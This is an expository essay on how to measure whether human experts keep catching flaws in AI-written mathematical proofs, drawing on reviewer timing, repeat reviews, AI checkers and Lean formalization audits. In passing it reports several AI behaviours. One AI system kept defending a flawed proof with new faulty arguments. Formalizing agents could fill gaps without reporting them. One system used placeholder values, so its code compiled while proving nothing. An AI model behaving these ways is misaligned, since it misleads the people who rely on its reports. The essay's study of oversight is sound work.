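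### When proofs arrive faster than verdicts

Longer reviews can create a backlog even if each verdict is as reliable as before. Suppose a group of journals receives 40 AI proofs a month and has 20 reviewers who can each give 10 hours a month, or 200 hours in total. A backlog will grow if the proofs take more than five hours of reviewer time each on average.

| Hours per verdict | Verdicts possible per month | Change in backlog per month |
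|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | None, with 40 hours to spare |
| 5 | 40 | None, with nothing to spare |
| 6 | 33 | About 7 more proofs |

If each verdict takes six hours, about 80 proofs are waiting after a year, and a new one waits more than two months for review. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts alone would occupy these reviewers for over fourteen months, even at four hours each.

Queues start to lengthen before reviewers run out of time, because proofs don't arrive evenly. In the simplest queueing model, which treats the reviewers as a single pool, the average number of proofs waiting or under review is ρ / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the available hours in use. That average rises from 4 to 19 when the time per verdict rises from 4 hours (ρ = 80%) to 4.75 hours (ρ = 95%). A real pool of 20 people wouldn't follow the formula exactly, but the sharp rise near full capacity is typical.

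This calculation has to include the hours spent on abandoned reviews. If the average review takes four hours but one in three ends without a verdict, each verdict takes an average of 4 / (2/3) = 6 hours of reviewing. The journals could then report that completed reviews still take four hours while the backlog grows every month.

A backlog alone is weak evidence that reviewers are losing the ability to find flaws, because it also grows if more proofs arrive or reviewers have less time. The organizer should report the number of proofs arriving, the reviewer hours available and the hours spent per verdict separately, since only a rise in hours per verdict suggests that checking is taking more work.

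### Hours in recent reviews

Most of the available figures are totals or rough estimates rather than logs. The experts in *QEDBENCH* spent more than 1,000 hours evaluating AI proofs of 272 university-level problems. Five models attempted each problem, producing up to 1,360 proofs, so the experts spent roughly 45 minutes on each proof. If two experts read every proof, each reading took about 22 minutes. They also had to justify their scores and mark the errors. Short proofs from standard courses evidently take little time to grade, but the total doesn't show how much longer the hard ones took.

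First Proof's referees reviewed solutions to research-level problems. Gilbert, who helped develop the problems, writes in *First Proof, Second Proof* that the organizers planned to bring the referees together for two days. If each of the 30 referees worked eight hours a day, they had 480 hours for 39 solutions. That is about 12 hours per solution, or four to six hours per report, depending on how many solutions had a third referee. Some referees may also have worked on their reports after the meeting.

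These hours partly reflect the schedule. A referee at a two-day meeting can't spend a week on a proof, even if it needs one, so referees might have spent almost the same time on harder problems and written less thorough reports.

In one report from the meeting, the referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to fix all the issues in an AI solution about von Neumann algebras, which are algebras of operators used in analysis and quantum theory. At eight hours a day, that is 16 to 40 hours of repair work, or roughly three to ten times the average time per report. A log should record repair time separately from checking time, because a referee may see in an afternoon that a proof needs a week of repairs.

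According to the Harvard Gazette (2026), an internal OpenAI model took 12 hours to prove a formula about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The physicists working with it then spent a week breaking down the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing a paper. We can't compare that week with a referee's hours because the time spent checking isn't recorded separately from the time spent writing.

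### The Yang–Mills proof

A single duration would be even more misleading for OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory exists mathematically. According to the company's announcement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) by Peter Woit of Columbia University, a model produced the written proof on 9 September and OpenAI finished formalizing it on 16 October. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October but gave the 1,147-page proof to five physicists instead of publishing it. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on releasing results called for the proof to be published immediately.

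The physicists began with the Lean code. In their second statement, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, reported that on 3 November they were checking that the code's definitions and problem statements were standard and that it matched the informal treatment. On 10 November they said they were satisfied and published the formalization, which is about a million lines long. But they said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

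In their fourth statement, on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. The same day, after criticism of the secrecy, they released all the material they still held, marked it as unassessed, and promised assessments later.

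The written proof is now public, but its review is unfinished and the dispute over what it proves continues. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit argues that the official description of the Millennium problem excludes this kind of existence proof unless other techniques establish further properties of the theory. Edward Witten, who helped write that description, called the result a "very important milestone" in Mint's article. OpenAI also claimed results about quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force, and about a chiral gauge theory that it linked to the Standard Model of particle physics. Woit calls the assessments of these results "highly incomplete" in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*.

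The committee reached a verdict on the formal theorem, but nobody on it claimed to have understood the whole written argument. The log therefore needs one entry for the check of the formal statement, which ended in a verdict, and another for the reading of the written proof, which is censored. A single entry of "1,147 pages, accepted after 15 days" would misleadingly imply a pace of 76 pages a day. The log should also show that outside readers couldn't start on the written proof until 25 November, so that a lack of reading hours before then isn't mistaken for lost interest or giving up.

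The Kepler referees had no complete formal proof to rely on, and their exhaustion left the result in doubt for years. The Yang–Mills committee could leave most of the logical steps to the computer, so the drop from four years to 15 days does not show that experts have become faster at reading proofs.

### When reviewers speed up

A fall in verification time would be good news if the proofs had become clearer or reviewers had better tools. A good explanation could save a careful reader days, and Woit reports that within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills Lean code, other groups were using AI agents to derive explanations of the proof from it.

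But reviewers also get faster when they skim. The journals with 20 reviewers could stop their backlog from growing by asking for a verdict after four hours instead of six. If λ were 0.1, the reviewers would then find 33% of the flaws instead of 45%. The queue and the average review would both get shorter, and an organizer who looked only at those numbers would think reviewing had improved.

Reviewers may also defer to somebody else's check. In a blog post, *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an AI proof of a result he had hoped to prove since 2016, when he proved a weaker version. He presumed the proof was correct because there was "supposedly a Lean formalization", and added that he would need time to digest it. He was not refereeing the proof, but a referee who reasoned the same way could return a verdict in an hour, which would look in the log like an unusually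 efficient review.

Deferring can be reasonable when others have checked that the formal statement is the right one, since there may then be little reason to repeat the kernel's work. But several people may defer to a check that nobody has done, so reviewers should log each important step they took on trust and what they relied on, whether a formalization, an AI checker or a colleague. After the verdict, the organizer can also pick a step at random and ask the reviewer to explain why it holds. A reviewer who checked the step should usually be able to explain it without working it out again.

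Planted flaws make it possible to tell useful speed from careless speed:

| Time per review | Share of planted flaws found | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady or rising | Better tools or clearer proofs |
| Falls | Falling | Skimming or deferring |
| Rises | Steady | Reviewers are compensating for harder work |
| Rises | Falling | Extra hours no longer make up for the difficulty |

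If reviewers take longer but find the same share of flaws, there is still time to recruit more reviewers or ask for clearer proofs. If both review time and the share of flaws found fall, the reviewers may be able to find the flaws but not be spending enough time on them. The organizer can test this by setting a longer minimum review time for some reviewers. If they find as many flaws as reviewers used to, the decline was due to haste.

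Reviewers who hurry may also reject more proofs on a vague suspicion, so the organizer should watch the false rejection rate as well.

Reviewers read a proof faster the second time because they remember it, so their times on the anchor set would fall even if nothing else had changed. In each round, the organizer should therefore time reviewers who have similar experience to the previous group but haven't seen the anchor proofs.

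### Harder mathematics, longer text or worse writing

Suppose last year's AI proofs had 20 pages and took 10 hours to check, and this year's have 40 pages and take 30 hours. Checking takes three times as long, but the mathematics isn't necessarily three times as hard, because the proofs are also twice as long.

Length comes first. If the anchor proofs show that checking time is proportional to the number of pages, doubling the length explains a rise from 10 hours to 20. The organizer then asks an expert to rewrite some proofs from each year more clearly, with the same argument and about the same length, and gives the rewritten versions to new reviewers. Suppose rewriting makes no difference to last year's proofs but cuts this year's from 30 hours to 24. Worse writing accounts for a factor of 30/24 = 1.25. The remaining factor, 24/20 = 1.2, is a rough estimate of the extra difficulty:

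2 (length) × 1.25 (writing) × 1.2 (difficulty) = 3.

The split is approximate. A good rewrite may explain an idea that made the mathematics seem hard, in which case some of the mathematical difficulty is counted as bad writing. It may also remove a natural flaw without anyone noticing, which would make the new version easier to check for a reason other than clearer writing. The person rewriting the proof should therefore keep every step of the original argument, even those that look wrong, and report the suspect steps to the organizer.

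First Proof's reports show why page counts aren't enough. All the following solutions passed, but their referees complained about how hard they were to read or check:

- A solution in computability theory spelled out so many trivial details that the referees struggled to follow the argument.
- A solution in combinatorial topology used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it, and the referees had to work out what it meant.
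- Another solution to the same problem was among the best written, according to one referee, but it barely mentioned which method it was using to compute homology, a way of detecting holes in a shape.
- A solution in algebraic combinatorics called some results "standard" when they came from recent papers that it didn't cite at that point.

Cutting the trivial details from the computability proof would shorten it, and adding the missing definition or citations to the other proofs would slightly lengthen them, but either change would probably make a proof quicker to check. Hours per page could therefore fall when an AI system pads its proofs and rise when it writes more concisely, regardless of any change in the mathematics.

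The log of questions helps tell these problems apart. Questions such as "What does this symbol mean?" and "Where is this result proved?" suggest bad writing. "Why does this inequality hold?" could mean either a skipped step or a hard one. If a short answer resolves the question, the problem was probably the writing. If several specialists need a day to answer it, the difficulty is more likely in the mathematics, or the step may be false.

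Mathematicians are already complaining about AI papers that Hindustan Times describes as "almost impenetrable to human minds". The papers may just be badly written. If rewritten versions still took far longer to check than older proofs of the same length, the warning would be more serious, because better editing could not fix the problem.

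## Re-checking accepted proofs with new reviewers

Audits, agreement and timing measure reviewers as they work. To learn how many of the AI proofs they have accepted are wrong, an organizer has to send some of those proofs to a new reviewer. This can be another expert, who may need days, or an AI checker, which costs a few dollars but also makes mistakes.

### Running a repeat review

The organizer draws proofs at random from everything the first reviewers accepted in a given period. Picking proofs people already doubt would inflate the number of errors. Each new reviewer gets the version the first reviewers read, without the name of the AI system, the earlier reports or the first verdict. The batch should also include some rejected proofs, because reviewers who knew that every proof had passed once might check less carefully.

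When a new reviewer rejects an accepted proof, a third expert examines the disputed step and the arguments on both sides without learning which verdict came first. The organizer counts the verdict as reversed only if the third expert confirms a fatal flaw.

Suppose 8 of 100 accepted proofs have fatal flaws. The new reviewers catch 5 of the 8 and wrongly reject 5% of the 92 sound proofs, or about 5. The organizer would then count about 10 reversals, more than the 8 flawed proofs. If a third expert checks the rejections and clears the sound proofs, the count falls to 5, which is too low because 3 flawed proofs passed both reviews.

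Dividing by the share of flaws that reviewers usually catch only partly corrects the undercount. If they catch 90% of planted flaws in an ordinary audit, the corrected number is 5 / 0.9 = 5.6, still well short of 8. At least one expert has already missed each flaw that remains in an accepted proof, so these flaws are probably harder to find than average.

Repeat reviews also need large samples. Five reversals in 100 proofs are compatible with a true reversal rate of about 2% to 11%. The organizer would need about 434 proofs in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. At 25 hours per proof, each round would take nearly 11,000 expert hours.

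The closest thing to a published repeat review of AI proofs was designed to compare AI systems. In *RMA*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared their own AI agent with other systems on First Proof's problems. They recruited ten mathematicians and assigned at least three to each problem, with the systems' names hidden and the solutions shuffled. They paid the mathematicians by the hour regardless of the verdict and let them decline problems outside their expertise.

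This panel passed 14 solutions by the four systems in First Proof's second batch. First Proof's own referees had passed 17, using the same standard of minor revisions or better. If both groups read the same files, at least three solutions (18% of the 17) went from pass to fail. There may have been more, since any switch from fail to pass would offset one from pass to fail. No third party settled the conflicts, so some of the new verdicts may be wrong.

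A change in the rule for combining verdicts can also create apparent reversals. For the first batch, Zhao and colleagues called a solution correct only if every expert on the panel did. Of ten solutions released by OpenAI, the panel called three correct, three incorrect and four inconclusive. If a single referee made the first decision and the repeat review required three independent reviewers to accept unanimously, each of whom rejects 5% of sound proofs, about 14% of the sound proofs accepted the first time would fail the second review. The organizer should use the same rule both times.

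### Estimating what both reviewers missed

The method for estimating how many flawed proofs two graders both missed also works for individual flaws. If one reviewer lists 12 flaws in a batch of proofs, another lists 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they listed 14 different flaws, so by this estimate they both missed one.

If only 3 flaws are on both lists, the estimated total rises to 40. The two lists then contain 19 different flaws, so 21 remain unfound.

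The general formula is called the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

total ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *k*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *k* is the number of shared flaws. The estimate tends to be too high when few flaws are shared, and the formula gives no answer when none are. Chapman's version reduces the first problem and avoids the second:

total ≈ (*n*₁ + 1) × (*n*₂ + 1) / (*k* + 1) − 1.

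| Flaws on both lists | Different flaws found | Lincoln–Petersen total | Chapman total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 15 | 14.9 |
| 3 | 19 | 40 | 34.8 |
| 0 | 22 | None | 142 |

With three shared flaws, the standard error of Chapman's estimate is about 10.6, so the 95% range runs from 19, the number already found, to about 56. The reviewers probably missed many flaws, but this range is too wide to tell how many.

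Deciding whether two reviewers found the same flaw takes judgment, because one may object to a false lemma and the other to the step that uses it. If one of the three matches were wrong, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate would rise from 40 to 60. Barkallah and colleagues faced this problem when they merged First Proof's referee reports into a single list of errors. They had an AI model quote the exact passage containing each error and name the referees who had raised it. An organizer could use the same kind of record to calculate overlap.

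Software engineers have applied these methods to inspections of designs and code since the early 1990s. In 2000, Lionel Briand and colleagues compared the estimates with the actual number of defects in inspected documents. When there were too few inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. The researchers recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

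Mathematical flaws surely vary in difficulty too. Suppose a batch has 20 easy flaws, which each reviewer finds 80% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer lists 18 flaws and 13 are on both lists, so the estimated total is 18 × 18 / 13 = 25. The reviewers found 23 different flaws and appear to have missed 2, but they actually missed 17. In general, the estimate is roughly

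true total / (1 + *v*²),

where *v* is the standard deviation of the flaws' chances of being found, divided by the average chance.

Flaws that neither reviewer could ever find still don't affect the overlap. Ten such flaws would raise the true total to 50, but the estimate would stay at 25. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot wouldn't help.

Overlap can also be misleadingly low. Suppose an analyst and an algebraist each find 80% of the flaws in their own half of the batch and 10% in the other half. If there are 40 flaws, split evenly between the halves, each reviewer finds 18, but they share only about 3.2, so the estimate is 101 flaws. The organizer should ask both reviewers to read everything, and should not interpret the estimate if they have very different expertise.

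### AI checkers as second reviewers

An AI checker might catch flaws that a whole field of experts overlooks. Barkallah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite each proof as a series of short pieces, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checked each piece separately and compared its objections with the original proof, to discard any objections that the rewriting had caused.

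The referees' merged reports listed 24 errors in the collection's 16 First Proof solutions. Using this method, GPT-5.5 found 66% of them in one run, and 23% of its objections matched nothing in the reports. When the same model judged each proof as a whole, it found 54% of the errors, and 24% of its objections matched nothing in the reports. Further runs of the better method raised the share of errors found to 71%.

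These figures assume that the referees found every error. If the checker found a real flaw that they had all missed, it would count as a false alarm, even though repeat reviews are meant to find such flaws. The researchers do allow for this in their other test set, 100 arXiv papers whose authors had disclosed only some of the errors. On those papers, eight runs with a smaller model cost about $8 per paper and missed roughly 40% of the disclosed errors.

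An AI model also decided whether each objection matched an error on the referees' list. The researchers examined eight of its matches and disagreed with two. An organizer should have an expert read the unmatched objections and at least a sample of the matched ones.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) uses a stricter method. The checker must write out each step in detail and identify which facts come from the proof, which come from the literature and which are routine. The checker accepts a proof only if it can complete every step, and rejects the proof if it confirms an error or makes no progress in five consecutive attempts.

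On 21 First Proof proofs, this checker rejected all ten flawed ones and 3 of the 11 sound ones. GPT-5.4, judging each proof as a whole, accepted an average of 2.33 of the ten flawed proofs. But a simpler version of the checker, which read sentence by sentence without the detailed bookkeeping, accepted only one flawed proof and rejected two sound ones. Both versions were right about 18 of the 21, so the extra rules may have made the checker stricter without making it better at telling flawed proofs from sound ones. With only ten flawed proofs tested, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

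All three false rejections came from conventions that specialists leave unstated. In one, the checker did not assume that a certain kind of group is linear, as experts in the field do. In the other two, it flagged a matrix condition that allowed zeros on the diagonal, which would make a later division impossible. Experts assume those entries are positive. A specialist could probably resolve such objections quickly, but an editor who relied on the checker alone would have rejected three sound proofs.

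Checking one step at a time can also miss contradictions between steps. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, two experts upheld 26 of the 29 errors that AI flagged in proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements*. An AI judge flagged 18 of the proofs when it checked their reasoning. It passed the other 11, but a separate AI audit flagged them because their assumptions about the positions of points, lines or circles contradicted each other. The experts confirmed all 11 errors found by the audit.

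The experts were coauthors of the study and read the AI's error analysis along with each proof, so the analysis may have influenced them. More importantly, no expert had accepted these proofs beforehand, so the 26 of 29 figure measures how often the AI's objections were right, not how often experts miss flaws. The experts also found no errors in a random sample of 18 proofs that the AI had accepted as valid alternatives to Euclid's, but with a sample this small, up to 15% of such proofs could still be flawed.

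### Checking published papers

Published papers have already passed expert review, so errors in them are evidence of what reviewers miss. *To Err Is Human* used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 papers from two AI conferences and a journal. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99% of papers. In a sample of 60 papers, the researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 flagged mistakes (83%).

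The researchers considered only 86 of the 263 mistakes substantive, meaning that they might change a result or seriously confuse a reader. Those 86 were 27% of everything the checker flagged. The share would probably be lower in a random sample, because the researchers had chosen papers with at least one mistake that the checker called substantive. In one substantive mistake, the proof of a theorem about neural networks wrongly assumed that if two graphs had the same overall representation, their individual nodes had to match.

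Of the 263 mistakes, the checker labelled 76 substantive and the researchers labelled 86, with 62 in common. The Lincoln–Petersen formula would give a meaningless estimate of 105 substantive mistakes from these counts, because the researchers only judged mistakes the checker had already found, so the two lists did not come from independent searches.

Using the same checker on papers from different years is better. In papers from the NeurIPS conference, the average number of flagged mistakes rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. A better checker can't explain the rise, and the number also rose when the researchers checked only the first ten pages to account for longer appendices. But the increase could come from more careless authors as well as less careful reviewers, so it is only weak evidence about review.

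A count of AI objections is even weaker evidence when experts have not confirmed them. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, reports that an AI system found errors in 3.6% to 13.6% of arXiv papers, depending on the field, but does not say how many of these errors experts confirmed. The paper gives the rate for category theory as 6.1% in one place and 0% in another. The system also flagged seven papers by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler, and in four cases it concluded that both Euler's argument and its own were wrong.

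### Finding a flaw without a hint

An AI system may confirm a flaw in a proof when someone points it out, but approve the same proof when asked to check it without that hint. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) tested several systems on Jean Tirole's 1985 paper about asset bubbles. More than 2,000 works cite the paper, but Toda and a coauthor had found an error in one of its proofs. The proof assumed that when another quantity shrinks to zero, the interest rate must approach a certain limit, which doesn't always follow.

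Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro all initially judged the result correct or essentially correct. Refine, a paid service for checking papers, raised only minor objections. Gemini kept defending the proof with new faulty arguments until Toda uploaded his published correction. ChatGPT Pro, by contrast, recognized the gap when Toda questioned the step, and after several more prompts it produced a counterexample with a complete proof.

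ChatGPT Pro found the error in a different paper, published by Narayana Kocherlakota in 1992, after the first prompt and without a hint. It also gave a proof that Toda considered more elegant than the published correction. But that correction had been public since 2023, so it may have been in the model's training data. Newer models are now available and may need less help.

All four papers Toda tested contained errors, and he knew where they were. The experiment therefore can't show how often a model would also concede an error if someone challenged a sound step. An organizer could measure this by raising the same kind of doubt about sound steps and flawed ones.

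The wording of even a general request can affect the result. Sun found that Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when asked to find flaws or nontrivial gaps rather than to judge whether each proof was correct. The model may have been trained on public discussions of those proofs, so the wording might not explain its accuracy. The organizer should still use the same prompt in every round, avoid pointing to a particular step, and record any hint a person gives later.

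### The machine-found share

One possible warning sign is the machine-found share, the proportion of expert-confirmed fatal flaws that a machine found first, after experts had passed the proof. Repairable errors don't count, so the mistakes that OSVerify found in eleven OpenAI preprints would count only if they were fatal.

Suppose experts review a batch of proofs with 40 fatal flaws, and an AI checker then reads every proof they accepted.

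| Situation | Found by experts | Found later by AI | Still unfound | Machine-found share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 30 | 5 | 5 | 14% |
| Better AI checker | 30 | 9 | 1 | 23% |
| Experts miss more | 20 | 10 | 10 | 33% |
| Experts and AI both miss more | 20 | 3 | 17 | 13% |

The share of accepted proofs in which the checker finds flaws rises if experts get worse, but also if the checker gets better. It can even fall if both miss more flaws, which is the worst case. To tell these cases apart, the organizer should run last year's checker alongside the new one and test both on planted flaws. If the old checker finds the same share of planted flaws as before but more natural flaws in accepted proofs, there is more reason to suspect the experts.

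The share also depends on when reviewers use AI. If they start running a checker before giving their verdicts, the machine will find fewer flaws after acceptance, and the share may drop towards zero even if the reviewers find almost nothing themselves. Reviewers should therefore log who or what first found each flaw, and some should keep working without AI.

A defender of AI-assisted review could say that none of this matters if the combined process works. In the second row of the table, experts and AI together catch 39 of the 40 flaws, up from 35. People who use the results have little reason to care who caught the flaws. Toda argues that a competent economist working with a leading model can already do better than current peer review.

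But people still have to judge whether an AI checker is right. The researchers rejected 53 of the 316 objections to published AI papers, and the experts rejected 3 of the 29 objections to proofs of Euclid's propositions. Reviewers who can no longer follow the arguments would have to accept the checker's results without verifying them, and might then reject sound proofs or accept flawed ones. A checker may also make the same mistakes as the AI system that wrote the proof. It is therefore a warning sign if reviewers catch fewer flaws without a checker, even if they still catch most flaws with one.

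The organizer can test directly whether experts are deferring to the AI by asking them to judge a mixture of correct and incorrect AI objections. If they uphold 90% of the correct objections but also 60% of the incorrect ones, they are largely deferring.

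## Counting errors found by later formalization

A second reader, human or machine, can accept the same plausible but flawed step as the first. The Lean kernel is less likely to accept it, so an organizer can formalize AI proofs that experts have already accepted and count how many have fatal flaws. The result depends heavily on which proofs the organizer picks and how they count those that nobody manages to formalize.

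### Running a formalization audit

The experts have to give their verdicts before formalization begins, since somebody who knows that a proof has compiled in Lean can no longer judge it independently. The organizer records each verdict with its date and the version of the proof, then draws proofs at random from the accepted ones and has a specialist confirm the formal statement of each theorem. The formalizers, who may be people or AI systems, get the same budget for every proof. They follow the written argument and note every place where they had to depart from it.

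| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | The written argument worked once the formalizers had filled in routine steps |
| Repaired | The proof had a repairable flaw, which the formalizers fixed |
| Argument refuted | The proof had a fatal flaw, but the theorem may still be true |
| Theorem refuted | The theorem as stated is false |
| Unfinished | The budget ran out before the formalizers reached any other outcome |

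The indicator is the share of expert-accepted proofs that later fall into either refuted class, reported with the delay between acceptance and refutation. It estimates the share of accepted proofs that contain errors.

A failure to compile doesn't refute a proof, since the formalizers may have made the mistake themselves. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that Claude's agents usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones early. Those errors were in the agents' plan, not in Wiles's argument. Before recording a refutation, the organizer needs either a counterexample to a step that the written proof relies on or an expert's judgment that a missing step isn't routine.

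Missing steps are harder to detect. If a proof relies on a true lemma that it never proves, no counterexample exists, and a capable AI formalizer may prove the lemma itself. In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed that their agents sometimes replaced a construction in the original proof with one that made later steps easier. Such changes are usually harmless, but an agent could also fill a fatal gap without reporting it, leading the organizer to count a flawed proof as sound.

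### Proofs that nobody finishes

Suppose an organizer tries to formalize 100 accepted proofs. Sixty pass unchanged, 25 need repair, 3 have fatal flaws and 12 remain unfinished. The share with fatal flaws is then between 3%, if all the unfinished proofs are sound, and 15%, if none are. Leaving out the unfinished proofs would give 3/88, or 3.4%, but that assumes they are no more likely to have fatal flaws than the others, and a proof with a fatal flaw is harder to finish formalizing than a sound one.

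Still, the formalization of a sound proof can also end up unfinished. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a failed attempt to formalize OpenAI's unit distance proof with a system that forbids assuming any theorem without proof. Mathlib lacked almost all the algebraic number theory that the proof needs, so the system used a dummy record in place of a number field and filled in the key step with placeholder values. The code compiled but proved nothing of substance, and the run stalled when later steps needed an actual number field. Other systems have since formalized the same proof.

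Chen and colleagues completed Lean proofs of three results that OpenAI had published in its October release without full verification. One of the three needed about a hundred auxiliary claims.

The organizer should record why each formalization attempt stopped. If an attempt stopped because a library was missing, that is not evidence against the proof. But if several attempts with good libraries stall at the same step, an expert should look at that step.

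Sampling error widens the range further. In a sample of 100 proofs, 3 refutations are compatible with a true share as low as 0.6%, and 15 fatal flaws are compatible with a true share as high as 24%.

As formalizers improve, they leave fewer proofs unfinished, which can make the experts look worse. Suppose the next round ends with 66 proofs unchanged, 26 repaired, 5 refuted and 3 unfinished. Refutations have risen from 3 to 5, but the fatal share now lies between 5% and 8%, which is within the earlier range of 3% to 15%. The experts may have improved, declined or stayed the same. Even ignoring sampling error, the organizer can be sure of a decline only if the new lower bound is above the old upper bound. Running the new formalizer on last round's unfinished proofs would make the comparison fairer.

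The result also depends on how experts distinguish "repaired" from "argument refuted". If a second expert decided that 5 of the 25 repairs needed fresh review, the range would move from 3–15% to 8–20%.

Turning any of these figures into a miss rate also requires knowing how many flawed proofs the experts rejected. Suppose they rejected 20 flawed proofs from the same batch. If 3 of the accepted proofs are fatally flawed, the experts missed 3 of 23 flawed proofs, or 13%. If 15 are, they missed 15 of 35, or 43%.

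### The unit distance proof

When OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that one of its models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, it said that external mathematicians had already checked the proof. The mathematicians also wrote a companion paper explaining the argument. Noga Alon, Melanie Wood and Thomas Bloom were among those who supported the result, according to Slashdot. In his blog post *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (Xena, 2026), Buzzard writes that he knew many of the mathematicians who vouched for the proof and trusted a few of them. He wanted to know whether anyone had formalized it, and nobody had yet.

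Six days later, the company Logical Intelligence told him that its system had done so. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) describes a formalization with 33,087 lines of Lean that assumes two textbook theorems, down from about 30 such assumptions at the start. The company reports no error in OpenAI's paper, but Buzzard found that the first version of the formalization misstated the external theorems. The system corrected these errors in a second version.

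The number theory behind those assumptions takes more than 100 pages to prove. In 2025, Buzzard thought formalizing the general theory it belongs to was a fantasy. On 26 June 2026, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a formalization that assumes nothing beyond the standard axioms. The company's model Sol had written 1.2 million lines of Lean, about half the size of Mathlib, in three weeks.

*Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) describes a third formalization, by the researchers' system Theo. It is 14,831 lines long and relies on the same two outside results as Logical Intelligence's version. Theo also formalized OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem in graph theory, assuming three classical theorems. The researchers report no error in either paper.

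The unit distance proof therefore belongs in the "unchanged" class, and the experts were right to accept it. The complete check came 37 days after the announcement. But this proof probably got far more attention than most. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* called it the first AI proof that would probably have appeared in mathematics' top journal if people had written it. Mathematicians who publicly vouch for such a result have more reason to be careful than an anonymous referee reviewing a routine manuscript.

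### Errors in papers written by people

Formalization has exposed fatal flaws in human papers that experts had accepted. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, examined a 2006 paper by four physicists about an extension of the Standard Model with a second set of Higgs fields. The paper asks when the model is stable, meaning that its potential energy can't fall without limit. For fields of overall size K > 0 in a direction k, the energy is

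V = K × J₂(k) + K² × J₄(k),

where J₂ and J₄ depend only on the direction. The 2006 paper claimed that the model is stable exactly when every direction has either J₄ > 0, or J₄ = 0 and J₂ ≥ 0. This condition does guarantee that the energy has a lower limit in each direction. But where J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, the lowest energy is −J₂² / (4J₄), and nothing in the condition stops that value from falling without limit as the direction changes.

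In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². In the direction k = (cos θ, −sin θ, 0), the lowest energy is roughly −1/θ², which is about −100 at θ = 0.1 and −10,000 at θ = 0.01. No single lower limit works for every direction, even though the 2006 condition holds. Lean verified the counterexample. The main theorem of the 2006 paper reworks the same condition, so it is also false.

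A physics journal had accepted the 2006 paper *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model*, and physicists had used it as a standard reference for twenty years. Tooby-Smith found no sign in the literature that anyone had doubted the theorem. He had chosen the paper because its mathematical style made it look easy to formalize and likely to be correct. He doesn't expect much damage to later work, because the error affects only borderline cases and many physicists use just the J₄ part. The paper's online version now includes his finding in its reference list.

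Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem uncovered an even older error. Antoine Chambert-Loir of Université Paris Cité found it while translating the old proof into Lean, and mathematicians soon repaired it, according to a summary of a New Scientist report relayed by Wheeler (2024) in *Article "Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof"*. A commenter in *Ongoing Lean formalisation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* says the error affected a key lemma of crystalline cohomology, a theory that geometers use to study equations modulo a prime number.

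The quick repair suggests that this case belongs in the "repaired" class, but if the fix needed fresh review, the flaw was fatal even though the lemma was true. Fixes tend to look routine once somebody has found them, so an organizer should ask a specialist who has seen the gap but not the repair whether fixing it would need fresh review.

This case also shows a limit of formalizations that assume earlier theorems. Theo normally assumes the results a paper cites, much as a referee does. A formalization of a modern paper that assumed the crystalline lemma would have compiled without revealing that the lemma's proof was wrong. The organizer should therefore report such formalizations separately and list what each one assumes.

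Theo found a more recent error in a combinatorics paper by Pham, about a year after reviewers accepted it for the 2025 meeting of STOC, a leading computer science conference. One of the paper's lemmas is false as stated, and Lean verified an explicit counterexample. The proof of a crucial inequality relies on that lemma, so it fails as written, and the outcome is "argument refuted". Theo assumed the inequality and proved everything else. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues stress that the paper's theorems may well be true.

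Theo formalized seven papers and refuted an argument in one, but this is weak evidence of how common such errors are. Even if the seven had been a random sample, the true share of papers with such errors could be anywhere from 0.4% to 58%.

### Few AI proofs have failed this way

It is hard to find a clear case in which experts accepted an AI-written research proof and formalization in Lean later exposed an error. The nearest example is minor. In July 2026, Buzzard had two AI systems write an exposition of the theory of finite flat group schemes, which he needed for his Fermat project. He read it without noticing that one claim was false. The day before a workshop, he gave the document to Logos, which had built an autoformalization tool. The next day, Logos told him that the claim was false and it had an explicit counterexample.

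*Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* reports that an AI system's document described a standard construction wrongly. Buzzard overlooked the error, then fixed it after formalization exposed it within about a day. This isn't a failure of expert review in the usual sense, because the document explained known mathematics and Buzzard wasn't refereeing it.

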